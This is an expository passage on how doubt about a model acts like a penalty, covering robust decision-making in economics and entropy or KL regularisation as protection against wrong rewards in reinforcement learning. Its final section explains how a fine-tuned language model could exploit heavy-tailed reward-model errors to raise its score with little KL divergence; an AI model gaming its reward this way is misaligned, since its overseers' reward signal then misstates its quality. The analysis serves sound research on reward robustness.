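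### Telling theta from the curvature of utility

Suppose an observer sees only bets on the unknown urn. The multiplier agent ranks them by the expected value of $-e^{-u(x)/\theta}$, where $x$ is her final wealth. An agent with no doubts and the utility function $v(x) = -e^{-u(x)/\theta}$ ranks them identically, so the observer can learn $v$ but cannot tell how much of it is due to $u$ and how much to $\theta$.

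The first bettor has logarithmic utility and a theta of 1, so $v(x)$ is $-1/x$. The second bettor has utility $-1/x$ and no doubts. Relative risk aversion, the standard measure of aversion to gambles over a percentage of wealth, is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for $-1/x$. Both bettors' reference model gives red an even chance in the unknown urn. The table lists the certain wealth each would accept in place of a bet.

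| Final wealth | Urn | Doubting bettor | Risk-averse bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 if red, $100 if black | Unknown | $150 | $150 |
| $400 if red, $100 if black | Unknown | $160 | $160 |
| $300 if red, $100 if black | Known, 50–50 | $173 | $150 |
| $400 if red, $100 if black | Known, 50–50 | $200 | $160 |

The observer can tell the two bettors apart with a single bet on the known urn, but not with any set of bets on the unknown one. The observer can also recover theta. The doubting bettor's answers for the known urn show that their utility is logarithmic, and their answers for the unknown urn give an apparent risk aversion of 2. With logarithmic utility, apparent risk aversion is $1 + 1/\theta$, so theta must be 1.

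The same identification problem arises with a market maker who doubts every part of her model equally. Her quotes match those of a trader with exponential utility because everything she trades depends on the model she doubts. A bet on a coin she trusted would distinguish the two, since she would value it at its mean and the trader with exponential utility would value it at less.

This method is easier to use in a laboratory than in real markets, which rarely offer gambles whose odds everybody accepts. Strzalecki also gives a version without objective lotteries, in a setting introduced by Ergin and Gul (2009), where the agent faces two subjective sources of uncertainty and may be more averse to one than to the other. The method also requires bets that someone can settle. Hansen and Sargent observe that theorists who infer preferences from choices usually want states that people can verify,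 whereas the parameters of a statistical model are never observed. Nobody can settle a bet on the true drift of a price, so an observer would have to use bets on the price itself, which combine doubt about the drift with ordinary risk.

### Scaling theta with the investor's value

A fixed theta makes the effect of doubt depend on wealth for an investor whose utility is $W^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $W$ is her wealth and $\gamma$ her relative risk aversion. When $\gamma$ is 3, doubling her wealth divides the ordinary terms of her Bellman equation by about 4 and the deduction for doubt by about 16. Her doubts would gradually stop affecting her portfolio as she grew richer, even though she had learned nothing.

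Maenhout (2004) avoided this by making theta proportional to the value function. Kroell and Steffensen (2026), in *Optimal portfolio choice under green transition timing risk*, describe the resulting preferences as homothetic, which means that the investor's choices, as fractions of her wealth, don't depend on how rich she is. Set $\theta = (1-\gamma)V/\xi$, with a constant $\xi$ that measures doubt. If a fraction $\pi$ of her wealth is in a stock with volatility $s$ and an average return $m$ above the riskless rate, the terms that involve $\pi$ become

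$$(1-\gamma)V\left[\pi m - \tfrac12(\gamma+\xi)\pi^2s^2\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{m}{(\gamma+\xi)s^2}.$$

The share of wealth an investor holds in the stock depends on doubt and risk aversion only through their sum. With $m$ at 6%, $s$ at 20% and $\gamma$ at 3, an investor without doubts holds half her wealth in the stock. A $\xi$ of 2 cuts this to 30%, the same share as an investor without doubts whose risk aversion is 5. In the doubting investor's worst case, the stock's expected excess return is 3.6% instead of 6%.

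If the doubtful investor also spends money along the way, a confident investor with ordinary expected utility no longer matches her. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 would make the confident investor more averse to risk, but also less willing to move consumption from one year to another. Recursive utility sets these two attitudes separately. The confident investor who matches her has recursive utility, with risk aversion $\gamma+\xi$ and the same willingness to move consumption over time as someone whose $\gamma$ is 3.

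The scaling makes theta harder to interpret because the penalty for distorting the model now depends on the value function, which in turn depends on the distortion the opponent chooses. Kroell and Steffensen instead multiply wealth by the likelihood ratio inside the utility function, which avoids adding a quantity measured in utility to one measured in entropy. For an investor with logarithmic utility, their version reduces to the ordinary relative-entropy penalty, which was already independent of wealth in that case.

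Doubt about only part of the model need not resemble risk aversion at all. Kroell and Steffensen's investor is unsure when a shift to a low-carbon economy will raise the price of "green" stocks and lower that of "brown" ones. Take one stock of each kind, uncorrelated, with the same 6% and 20% as before. The shift has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and would raise the green stock by 20% and halve the brown one. Near the end of the investment period, their formulas give these holdings as percentages of wealth:

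| Investor | Green stock | Brown stock |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion 3, no doubt | 54 | 39 |
| Risk aversion 3, doubt about timing | 56 | 34 |
| Risk aversion 4, no doubt | 41 | 29 |

In this row, the doubting investor has a doubt parameter of 10, plans for an arrival rate of 3.6% a year and moves from the brown stock towards the green one. Greater risk aversion instead reduces both holdings.

### Certainty equivalence with distorted forecasts

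The link between doubt and patience comes from a model of saving called the linear-quadratic permanent-income model. Each quarter a consumer receives an uncertain income and decides how much to spend and how much to save at a fixed interest rate. She wants to minimise the discounted total of $(b - c_t)^2$, where $c_t$ is her consumption and $b$ is a "bliss level" of consumption that she cannot afford.

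If such a consumer trusts her model of income, she can first work out what she would do if she knew all her future incomes, then replace each one with her best forecast. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved in the 1950s that this shortcut, known as certainty equivalence, gives the best decision whenever payoffs are quadratic, the dynamics are linear and the shocks are normal. More volatile income makes her worse off but doesn't change her decisions.

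Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that when the consumer doubts her model, the first step stays the same and only the forecasts change, because she now makes them with the worst-case model. Their proof treats her as the pessimist described earlier, who takes the worst case as given, so the original theorem applies to her. The decision rule would be the same if every random shock were zero and only the opponent's pushes remained.

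The decision now depends on the level of noise, because more noise lets the opponent do more harm for the same amount of entropy. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* includes a problem in which an agent steers a variable back to zero. Without correction, the variable keeps 90% of its value each period, and the agent's loss is the square of the variable plus the square of her correction. With the lecture's parameters, a confident agent corrects 52% of any deviation, whatever the noise. An agent with a theta of 5 corrects 54% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 61% when it is 1.

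### Saving as if more patient

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, estimated a version of the saving model on quarterly US data. They showed that a consumer who doubts her model of income can consume and save exactly like one who trusts it but has a higher discount factor, which puts more weight on the future.

Hansen and Sargent illustrate this with a simpler income process. They measure doubt by $\sigma = -1/\theta$. Their $\theta$ multiplies the square of the opponent's push, without the earlier factor of one half. The interest rate exactly offsets a discount factor of 0.9971. In the table, the shortfall is the gap between bliss and actual consumption.

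| Consumer | Discount factor | $\sigma$ | Share of shortfall expected to remain next quarter | Effect of a typical income shock on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9971 | 0 | 1 | 4.38 |
| Doubting | 0.9971 | −0.0000002 | 0.9976 | 8.05 |
| Patient | 0.9995 | 0 | 0.9976 | 8.05 |

The first consumer expects her consumption to stay where it is. The other two spend less now and expect their consumption to rise. They also react more strongly to bad news about income, because a loss of income has to reduce consumption at some point and both take more of the cut at once. The patient consumer does so because she cares more about later years, and the doubting one because she fears that later incomes will disappoint. The doubting consumer's shortfall does not tend to shrink under her worst-case model, but it does under the reference model because her income is higher, on average,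 than she planned for.

This precautionary saving differs from the usual kind. As QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* points out, the usual kind requires convex marginal utility, so that bad outcomes hurt disproportionately. Marginal utility is linear in this model, so a confident consumer would save nothing extra in response to risk.

Write $\hat\beta$ for the doubting consumer's discount factor and $\tilde\beta$ for the patient consumer's. Hansen and Sargent's formula for the match can be written as

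$$\tilde\beta = \frac{\hat\beta}{2d}\left[1+\hat\beta+\sqrt{(1+\hat\beta)^2-4\hat\beta d}\,\right], \qquad d = 1+\sigma\alpha^2.$$

Here $\alpha = 8.05$ is the effect of a shock under the doubting consumer's own rule. With this value, QuantEcon computes $\tilde\beta = 0.99953$. Using the confident consumer's 4.38 would wrongly give 0.9981. In annual terms, doubt has the same effect on saving as a fall in the consumer's discount rate from about 1.2% to 0.2%.

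The formula is awkward to use because $\alpha$ depends on $\sigma$, so we need to solve the doubting consumer's problem first. With the simple income process there is a way round this. Let $K$ be the change in the present value of lifetime income caused by a shock of one standard deviation. Substituting the consumption rule for $\alpha$ gives

$$\tilde\beta = \hat\beta\,\frac{1+\hat\beta\sigma K^2}{1+\sigma K^2}.$$

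A typical shock changes this quarter's income by only 5.6 units, but it fades so slowly that $K$ is about 1,510. Even a $\sigma$ as small as −0.0000002 therefore has a noticeable effect, because $\sigma K^2$ is −0.46, and the formula again gives 0.9995.

These parameters come from two papers, although QuantEcon credits them all to the 1999 study. According to Hansen and Sargent's 2004 paper, the discount factor of 0.9971 and the estimated two-component income process come from the 1999 study. Hansen and Sargent then approximated the two components with a single one and set $\sigma$ at −0.0000002 for their own example. The 0.9995 therefore illustrates the equivalence and is not an estimate of how much Americans doubt their income forecasts.

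Different pairs of doubt and discount factor can produce the same behaviour. A consumer with the same $\sigma$ and a discount factor of about 0.9958 behaves exactly like the confident consumer in the table, since her impatience cancels the effect of her doubt. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* describes an economy of such consumers, who differ in how far they trust the model of their income but all follow the same saving rule.

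### Why asset prices differ

The doubting consumer and the patient consumer would pay the same price for a riskless bond, but they value risky assets differently. Consider a contract that insures against bad income shocks. Next quarter, its holder receives one unit of consumption for each standard deviation the shock falls below its mean under the reference model, and gives up one unit for each standard deviation it rises above. The contract's average payoff under that model is zero.

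The patient consumer values the contract because it pays when she is short of consumption. If her current shortfall is $\mu$, the contract is worth $\tilde\beta\alpha/\mu$ to her. The doubting consumer adds $\hat\beta w$ to this, where $w$ is the average size of the bad shock under her worst-case model. She does so because the contract makes money on average under that model. With a shortfall of 500 units, the contract is worth 0.016 units to the patient consumer and about 0.17 to the doubting one.

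Their saving doesn't reveal this difference, because saving depends on the combined effect of discounting and pessimism. The price of a risky claim, however, depends on how much the buyer wants consumption in each possible outcome, and the worst-case model shifts weight towards the bad outcomes, which a higher discount factor does not do. In Hansen and Sargent's account, the two consumers' value functions depend on savings and income in the same way, but the doubting consumer makes an extra adjustment for risk when she evaluates next quarter's position.

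Economists can therefore use data on consumption and investment to find which pairs of doubt and discount factor fit, then use asset prices to choose among them. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) extends the analysis to an economy where people can't observe part of the state. Asset prices in that economy include a "market price of Knightian uncertainty" (Knightian uncertainty is another name for ambiguity).

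Prices can distinguish doubt from patience, but not from every kind of risk aversion. The risk-sensitive agent described earlier trusts her model but solves the same equation as the doubting consumer. Her value function and adjustment for risk are therefore the same, and she would also pay 0.17 for the contract. If patience can't explain the price of insurance, an economist still has to decide between doubt and a dislike of variation in future value.

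### An insider whose doubt makes her trade faster

Doubt has made the market makers hold smaller inventories, the investors buy less stock and the consumer save more, but it makes the insider in *Robust Trading for Ambiguity-averse Insiders* trade more aggressively.

She trades in the model of Chau and Vayanos (2008). At regular auctions, she privately observes the true profitability of a company whose shares pay a fluctuating dividend. A market maker sets the price after seeing the dividend and the total volume of orders, which mixes her orders with those of people who trade for unrelated reasons. The more she trades on her information, the faster the market maker learns it, which gives her a reason to trade slowly.

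She is unsure how the market maker forms his estimate. She can't see the other orders, so she can't tell whether an odd price reflects unusual orders or his error. The opponent in her problem pushes his estimate towards the truth, which would destroy her advantage. This puts any profits she leaves for later at risk, so she takes more of them now.

When auctions are very frequent, her orders are proportional to

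$$\frac{\sigma_l}{\sigma_g}\sqrt{2\kappa + r + a\,\sigma_g\sigma_l}$$

times the gap between the true profitability and the market maker's estimate. Here $a$ measures her doubt (it is the inverse of a theta), $r$ is the discount rate and $\kappa$ is the speed at which profitability returns to its long-run average. The volatilities of profitability and of the other traders' orders are $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_l$. With values based on Coca-Cola's shares ($\kappa = 0$, $r = 0.02$, $\sigma_g = 0.62$, $\sigma_l = 1$), raising $a$ from 0 to 1 makes her trade 5.7 times as intensively.

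The effect is smaller but still large when auctions are less frequent. In one simulation with hourly auctions, half of the gap between the price and the share's true value disappears in about 12 trading days if she has no doubts and in about 4 if $a$ is 1, so doubt makes prices more informative.

In the formula, doubt adds to the discount rate. An insider with $a$ at 0.1 who discounts her profits at 2% a year trades as intensively as a confident insider who discounts hers at 8.2%. Doubt therefore makes the insider act as if she were less patient, because she fears losing an opportunity and hurries to use it. It made the consumer act as if she were more patient, because she fears for her future income and saves to prepare.

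Doubt no longer matches impatience when the volume of other people's orders changes. If the trader has no doubt, this volume doesn't affect how much of her information the price reveals, whatever the discount rate. With doubt, more trading by others makes her profits less certain, and she reveals her information faster. The match with risk-sensitive preferences described earlier holds at any volume.

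In many other models, ambiguity-averse investors trade less and stay out of the market until the price is good enough to overcome their doubts. Vitale, who wrote the insider paper, attributes the contrast to three features of the model. The insider doubts how the market sets prices, not what the company is worth; she takes account of her own effect on the price; and she plans over many auctions. In a sense she is still cautious, since she gives up some expected profit to make her total profit less uncertain, so it would be a mistake to read her fast trading as confidence in the model.

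### Is theta a free parameter?

Nobody observes theta directly, so a critic can object that it is a free parameter. An economist who needs a larger risk premium, or more saving, could assume more doubt. Proponents of the theory took this problem seriously. In slides on multiplier preferences, for example, Strzalecki's list of open questions included what the parameters mean and how to measure them.

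According to his paper, choices between objective and subjective bets determine theta, so it is in principle no less observable than risk aversion. This works for the agent and bets in question, but a theta measured with urns may not apply to the stock market, since someone might distrust an urn filled by a stranger much more, or much less, than a century of stock returns.

Hansen, Sargent and Wang replied by limiting theta with the error-rate test described earlier. The doubting investor who planned for an excess return of 3.6% passes this test easily, because with a hundred years of data a statistician would still pick the wrong model about 27% of the time. The test sets only an upper limit on reasonable doubt, so an investor with no doubts would also pass it.

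Theta would also be more tightly constrained if a single value had to explain several kinds of behaviour. In the permanent-income model, however, data on consumption and saving fit any moderate amount of doubt as long as the discount factor adjusts, so theta has to be determined from asset prices alone. An economist who chooses theta to match the reward that investors demand for holding shares needs another observation, such as the price of a different risky asset, to test whether doubt is the right explanation.

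## Policy penalties as protection against wrong rewards

Economists started with doubt and found that it acts like a penalty. Researchers in reinforcement learning found this equivalence after they had already added a penalty to make training work better. Their results assume that the agent's model of how the world changes is correct and that only the rewards are in doubt.

### Learning from rewards

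Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. In each state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(a,s)$ and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy to raise the total discounted reward. The policy may be random, with $\pi(a|s)$ the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. If the agent can see the whole state, some deterministic policy is optimal, so maximising reward never requires randomising.

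Many algorithms subtract a convex function of the policy from the reward, which is called policy regularisation. A common choice is the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$, multiplied by a weight $1/\beta$, so a low $\beta$ means a strong penalty. If the reference policy gives every action equal probability, subtracting this penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding a bonus for the policy's Shannon entropy, which measures its randomness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses that bonus.

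Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, found problems with each of several justifications that practitioners have given for the entropy bonus. One is that the bonus encourages exploration, but other methods also produce random policies, and many papers train a random policy and then test a deterministic version. Another, based on probabilistic inference, leads to a risk-seeking agent if taken literally. A third is that the bonus may make the optimisation smoother, but this does not explain why solving the smoothed problem should give a good answer to the original one.

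### From a penalty to a set of rewards

Take a single decision first. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac1\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, rewrite the penalty with a convex conjugate. The conjugate of a convex function $f$ is

$$f^*(\Delta) = \max_\mu \sum_a \mu(a)\Delta(a) - f(\mu),$$

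and a well-behaved convex function is the conjugate of its own conjugate. It helps to extend the KL penalty to any non-negative weights $\mu$, whether or not they sum to one:

$$f(\mu) = \frac1\beta\sum_a\left[\mu(a)\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \mu(a) + \pi_0(a)\right].$$

For genuine probabilities the last two terms cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mu = \pi_0 e^{\beta\Delta}$, so

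$$f^*(\Delta) = \frac1\beta\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)} - 1\right].$$

Taking the conjugate a second time recovers the penalty as a maximum over $\Delta$:

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \max_\Delta\; \sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a) - \frac1\beta\left[\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)} - 1\right].$$

Here $\Delta(a)$ is an amount that an opponent subtracts from the reward for action $a$, and the term in brackets determines what it pays for doing so. Its best choice is

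$$\Delta^*(a) = \frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With this choice the sum in the brackets is $\sum_a\pi(a) = 1$, so the opponent pays nothing. We can therefore replace the payment with a limit:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

When $\Delta$ is within the limit, the term in brackets is never positive, so $\Delta$ can reduce the agent's reward by at most the KL penalty, and $\Delta^*$ reduces it by exactly that amount. Maximising reward minus the penalty is therefore equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward $r - \Delta$ over every $\Delta$ within the limit.

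This equivalence is unusually strong because the two objectives give the same value to every policy, whereas the doubting market maker and her penalised colleague valued some inferior plans differently. The limit also depends only on $\pi_0$ and $\beta$, so the opponent has the same options whatever the agent does.

The exponential duality also applies here, with the roles reversed. In Hansen and Sargent's problem, the opponent is penalised by relative entropy, and the agent's objective becomes an exponential average. Here the agent is penalised by relative entropy, and an exponential average limits the opponent's choice of rewards.

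### Two actions

Suppose the first action has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy weights each action by $\pi_0 e^{\beta r}$, so it picks the first with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. The opponent subtracts $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ from the first reward and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$ from the second, which raises the second by 0.62. Both rewards are then 0.62.

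The penalised objective, which is the policy's expected reward (0.73) minus its KL penalty (0.11), gives the same figure. The table shows how other policies compare.

| Probability of first action | Expected reward as given | KL penalty | Worst-case rewards | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.41 and 1.61 | 0.53 |
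| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 and any amount | 0.31 |

An agent that always picks the first action is easy to exploit. The opponent can raise the second reward as much as it likes, because the agent never collects it, and doing so lets the opponent subtract 0.69 from the first reward.

At the best policy, the two rewards must be equal after the opponent's changes. If the first action still had a higher reward, the agent could gain by choosing it more often. The opponent would respond by cutting that reward further, and this would continue until neither side could improve. Brekelmans and colleagues relate this to the indifference condition in game theory, where a player who mixes two actions must do equally well from both. With equal rewards, any policy would earn 0.62, but the agent keeps its mix at 0.73 because a different mix would give the opponent a better reply.

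A weaker penalty limits the opponent more. With $\beta$ at 10, the opponent can subtract only 0.07 from the first reward, and the agent picks the first action more than 99.99% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the agent picks it only 52% of the time, and the opponent's changes leave both rewards at 0.51. In general, the opponent can subtract at most $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}$ from the reward for action $a$, so it can lower rewards further for actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

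### Many decisions

In a longer problem the same limit applies in each state separately. The reward for an action is replaced by $Q(a,s)$, the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \frac1\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\beta Q(a,s)}.$$

Under the best policy, the opponent subtracts each action's advantage, $Q(a,s) - V(s)$, from its reward. This lowers the reward for actions that look better than average and raises it for the rest.

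Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the goal, the opponent lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The agent hardly deviates from the direct route when the penalty is weak. A strong penalty makes it spread its choices more widely and tolerate larger reward cuts, but lowers the value of its objective.

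The designer can write down both the penalty and the opponent's limit before solving the problem. Only the specific rewards that the agent guards against depend on the solution. In the antenna example, the engineer's distrust was given in advance, but the matching penalty had to be computed.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, find that the worst-case reward for an entropy bonus has the form

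$$r'(a,s) = V(s) - \gamma E[V(s')],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. They also prove that the regularised policy is an optimal policy for the worst-case reward, and take this as reassurance that the policy maximises some ordinary reward. For entropy and KL penalties this is less reassuring than it sounds. If we add up $r'$ over time, each discounted $-\gamma E[V(s')]$ cancels the $V$ of the following state, and the total is $V(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal for such a reward, just as every policy earned 0.62 with two actions.

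### Versions of the result

Brekelmans and colleagues credit Ortega and Lee (2014) with the result for a single decision and a KL penalty. Eysenbach and Levine proved a version for many steps and an entropy bonus. In their version, the opponent picks any policy $q$ and replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \log q$.

A later paper by the same two researchers, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), limits the average of $\log\sum_a e^{r - r'}$ over the states that the policy visits, so the opponent can concentrate its changes where they hurt most. The theorem describes this limit as a positive number $\epsilon$, but the equality is exact only when the limit is zero, because a positive limit would let the opponent lower the total reward by a further $\epsilon$. The paper also covers uncertainty about the dynamics, but proves only a lower bound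 for that case.

Husain and colleagues allow any concave objective that depends on how often the agent takes each action in each state. This includes imitation learning, where the agent has no reward function and tries to match an expert's behaviour. The opponent may choose any reward, but its penalty grows as that reward moves away from the original. They show that the robust and penalised problems have the same optimal value, which is a weaker result than showing that every policy has the same value in both.

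*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible reward errors and deriving the penalty from it. The penalty is the largest expected loss that any error in the set could cause the policy. If the vector of errors in a state has length at most $\alpha$, the penalty there is $\alpha\|\pi\|$, where $\|\pi\|$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. A designer who knows roughly how wrong the rewards might be can use that estimate to set the penalty, and solving the penalised problem takes no more iterations than solving an ordinary one.

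To obtain a KL penalty, Derman and colleagues need an uncertainty set that changes with the policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the opponent may subtract at most $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the reward for each action. This makes the result less informative, because the penalty itself defines how much the opponent can subtract, and that limit differs between policies. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues found contains this one, and for KL it is the same for every policy.

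| Work | What the agent is charged or paid for | Type of result | Rewards the opponent may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine, 2019 | Entropy of its actions | Equal for every policy | $r - \log q$, for any policy $q$ |
| Eysenbach and Levine, 2021 | Entropy of its actions | Equal for every policy; a bound for dynamics | Limited on average over the states visited |
| Husain and colleagues | Any convex function of its visits to states and actions | Equal at the optimum | Any, at a price |
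| Derman and colleagues | A function derived from the set | Equal for every policy | Chosen by the designer, or dependent on the policy for KL |
| Brekelmans and colleagues | KL and related divergences | Equal for every policy | For KL, the exponential limit |

### One policy, several fears

These versions can explain the same policy as protection against different reward errors. The agent described earlier, for example, picks an action worth 1 with probability 0.73 and an action worth 0 with probability 0.27. Its designer might have produced this policy with an entropy bonus, a KL penalty or a set of possible reward errors with length up to 1.69.

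| Explanation | Rewards the agent guards against | Probability of first action if its reward rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus of weight 1 | 1.31 and 1.31 | 0.95 |
| KL penalty, uniform reference, $\beta = 1$ | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Errors of length up to 1.69 | −0.58 and −0.58 | 1 |

With the entropy bonus, the opponent can only raise rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues find this form of robustness unsatisfying because the opponent cannot choose the original rewards, and strengthening the bonus appears to make the policy less robust. They recommend the KL version because it lets the opponent lower some rewards.

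In a single decision, however, the two versions differ only by a constant. Subtracting $\log 2$, or 0.69, from every reward in the entropy set gives the KL set and lowers the guaranteed return by the same amount, from 1.31 to 0.62. Adding a constant to both rewards never changes a choice, so no experiment on this agent could show which version is right. The explanation based on error length does make a different prediction, that the agent stops randomising when the first reward rises to 3.

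Eysenbach and Levine give another explanation, which involves no opponent. An agent repeatedly searches for a hidden target, using the same probabilities on every try, and wants to find it in as few tries as possible. Its best policy is to pick each option in proportion to the square root of the probability that the target is there. For example, if there are two doors and the agent believes the target is behind the first with probability 0.88, it should choose that door 73% of the time, and would need 1.65 tries on average. Choosing each door half the time, or choosing the first door 88% of the time, would take 2 tries on average.

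### When the agent can stop early

The constant that separates an entropy bonus from a KL penalty matters when the agent's choices affect how many decisions it faces. In *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) study agents that build proteins or molecules piece by piece. A proxy model scores the finished object, and researchers want a varied list of promising candidates to test in a laboratory.

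Suppose an agent has built a protein with a score of 5. It can stop, or add three more amino acids from the usual 20, which gives 8,000 possible results that all score 0. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, continuing is worth $\log 8000$, or about 9, only because there are so many ways to continue, so the agent stops just 1.8% of the time. With a KL penalty and a reference policy that stops half the time and otherwise picks amino acids evenly, continuing is worth 0 and the agent stops 99.3% of the time.

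The KL penalty has the opposite fault. If one of the 8,000 longer proteins scored 5 and the rest scored 0, continuing would be worth only 0.02, so the agent would have little reason to look for the good one. Jiralerspong and colleagues therefore mix the two penalties:

$$\frac1\omega\left[q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,d) - (1-q)\,H(\pi)\right].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q$ between 0 and 1 sets the mix. The reference policy $d$ favours actions that the agent already rates highly. They report that an algorithm based on this penalty found better candidates than its competitors on both synthetic and real tasks, and that the candidates were still varied.

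They also interpret regularisation as protection against errors in the proxy score that build up as the agent adds each piece. Applying the same duality as before to their penalty gives the limit

$$\sum_a d(a)^q\,e^{\omega\Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

With $q$ at 1 this is the KL limit, and with $q$ at 0 it is the entropy limit. When $q$ is above 0, the opponent can cut rewards least for actions with a high $d(a)$, which are the ones the agent currently favours. This is a drawback if the main worry is that the proxy overrates the candidates it scores highest.

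### Rewards that rank every policy alike

Many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, changes the total return of every policy by the same constant. Engineers use this technique, known as potential-based reward shaping, to speed up learning.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an opponent wastes effort moving between equivalent rewards. In theory it gains nothing from these moves, but it estimates its progress from a limited number of trials, and noise in the estimates causes it to make them anyway. Liu and colleagues keep only one reward from each group of equivalent rewards and prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged.

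The proof relies on the convention that shaping leaves the total return unchanged. In the paper's illustration, two actions lead to the same next state, and their rewards can each take any value from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, so the illustration reduces the square of possible reward pairs to a line. If no later rewards followed, this reduction would change which policy is robust. In the original square, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If the second reward is fixed at 0, the first ranges from −1 to 1, and the robust agent always picks the second action. If the two rewards are instead centred around zero, it picks each action half the time. The convention prevents this by requiring later rewards to cancel any shift in these two.

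Liu and colleagues report that, across several benchmarks, their method achieved higher returns in fewer training steps than other robust methods and lost less when they altered the rewards. For entropy and KL penalties, these gains must come from easier learning, because shaping adds the same constant to the objective for every policy, so the original and simplified problems have the same best policy.

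### Errors the penalty does not cover

The derivation of the KL limit uses no evidence about how rewards go wrong. The designer picks a penalty, often to make training stable, and that choice determines the set of rewards the policy is protected against. With two actions, the opponent can subtract 0.38 from the first reward only if it adds at least 0.62 to the second. Suppose the designer has overrated the first action by 0.5 and is right about the second. This ordinary mistake lies outside the set, and the policy earns 0.37, which is less than the guaranteed worst case of 0.62.

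Experiments that draw rewards from the same set cannot show whether that set resembles real mistakes. Eysenbach and Levine tested their 2019 result on ten problems with five actions each. The maximum-entropy agent reached the best possible worst-case reward, but an established method for solving games did so only when it could also see the rewards for actions it had not taken. In 2021 Eysenbach and Levine used four simulated control tasks, and again only the maximum-entropy agent did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is $r - \log\pi$, and its expected total is the objective that the maximum-entropy agent had trained on. The tests confirm the mathematics and show that the algorithm works, but they provide little evidence about whether it protects against a badly designed reward.

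The duality does give a guarantee for errors outside the set. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the stated reward exceeds the true one. Then

$$E_\pi[r_{\text{true}}] \;\ge\; E_\pi[r] - \frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac1\beta\log E_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta\Delta}\right].$$

The last term is zero at the edge of the opponent's set and positive outside it. For the designer who overrated the first action by 0.5, it is 0.28, so the guarantee falls from 0.62 to 0.34, which is below the 0.37 that the policy earns. To use this formula, the designer needs evidence about the errors, especially how large they get under the reference policy.

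### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model to produce responses that score well under a reward model, which predicts human preferences, while penalising its KL divergence from the original model. We can treat each whole response as one action and the original model as the reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues say their result is especially relevant to learning from human preferences, because the reward is an uncertain estimate.

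The guarantee is useful if large errors are rare enough. Suppose that, over responses from the original model, the reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The last term is then $\beta/2$. If a fine-tuned model has a KL divergence of $K$, the most favourable $\beta$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2K}$ points on how much the reward model overrates its responses on average, which is 2 points when $K = 2$.

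Kwa and colleagues (2024) found that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, for which very large mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the formula gives no guarantee however strong the penalty. This differs from the case of the robust agent with unbounded losses, where a higher theta could avoid the breakdown point.

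For example, suppose the original model produces a response overrated by more than $m$ points with probability $1/m^2$. One response in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A fine-tuned model that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Rarer errors can raise the score more with less divergence. If the model instead gives responses overrated by more than a million points 0.1% of the time, its average score rises by about 1,000 points, at a divergence of 0.02. The quality hardly changes, because the other 99.9% of responses are as good or bad as before.

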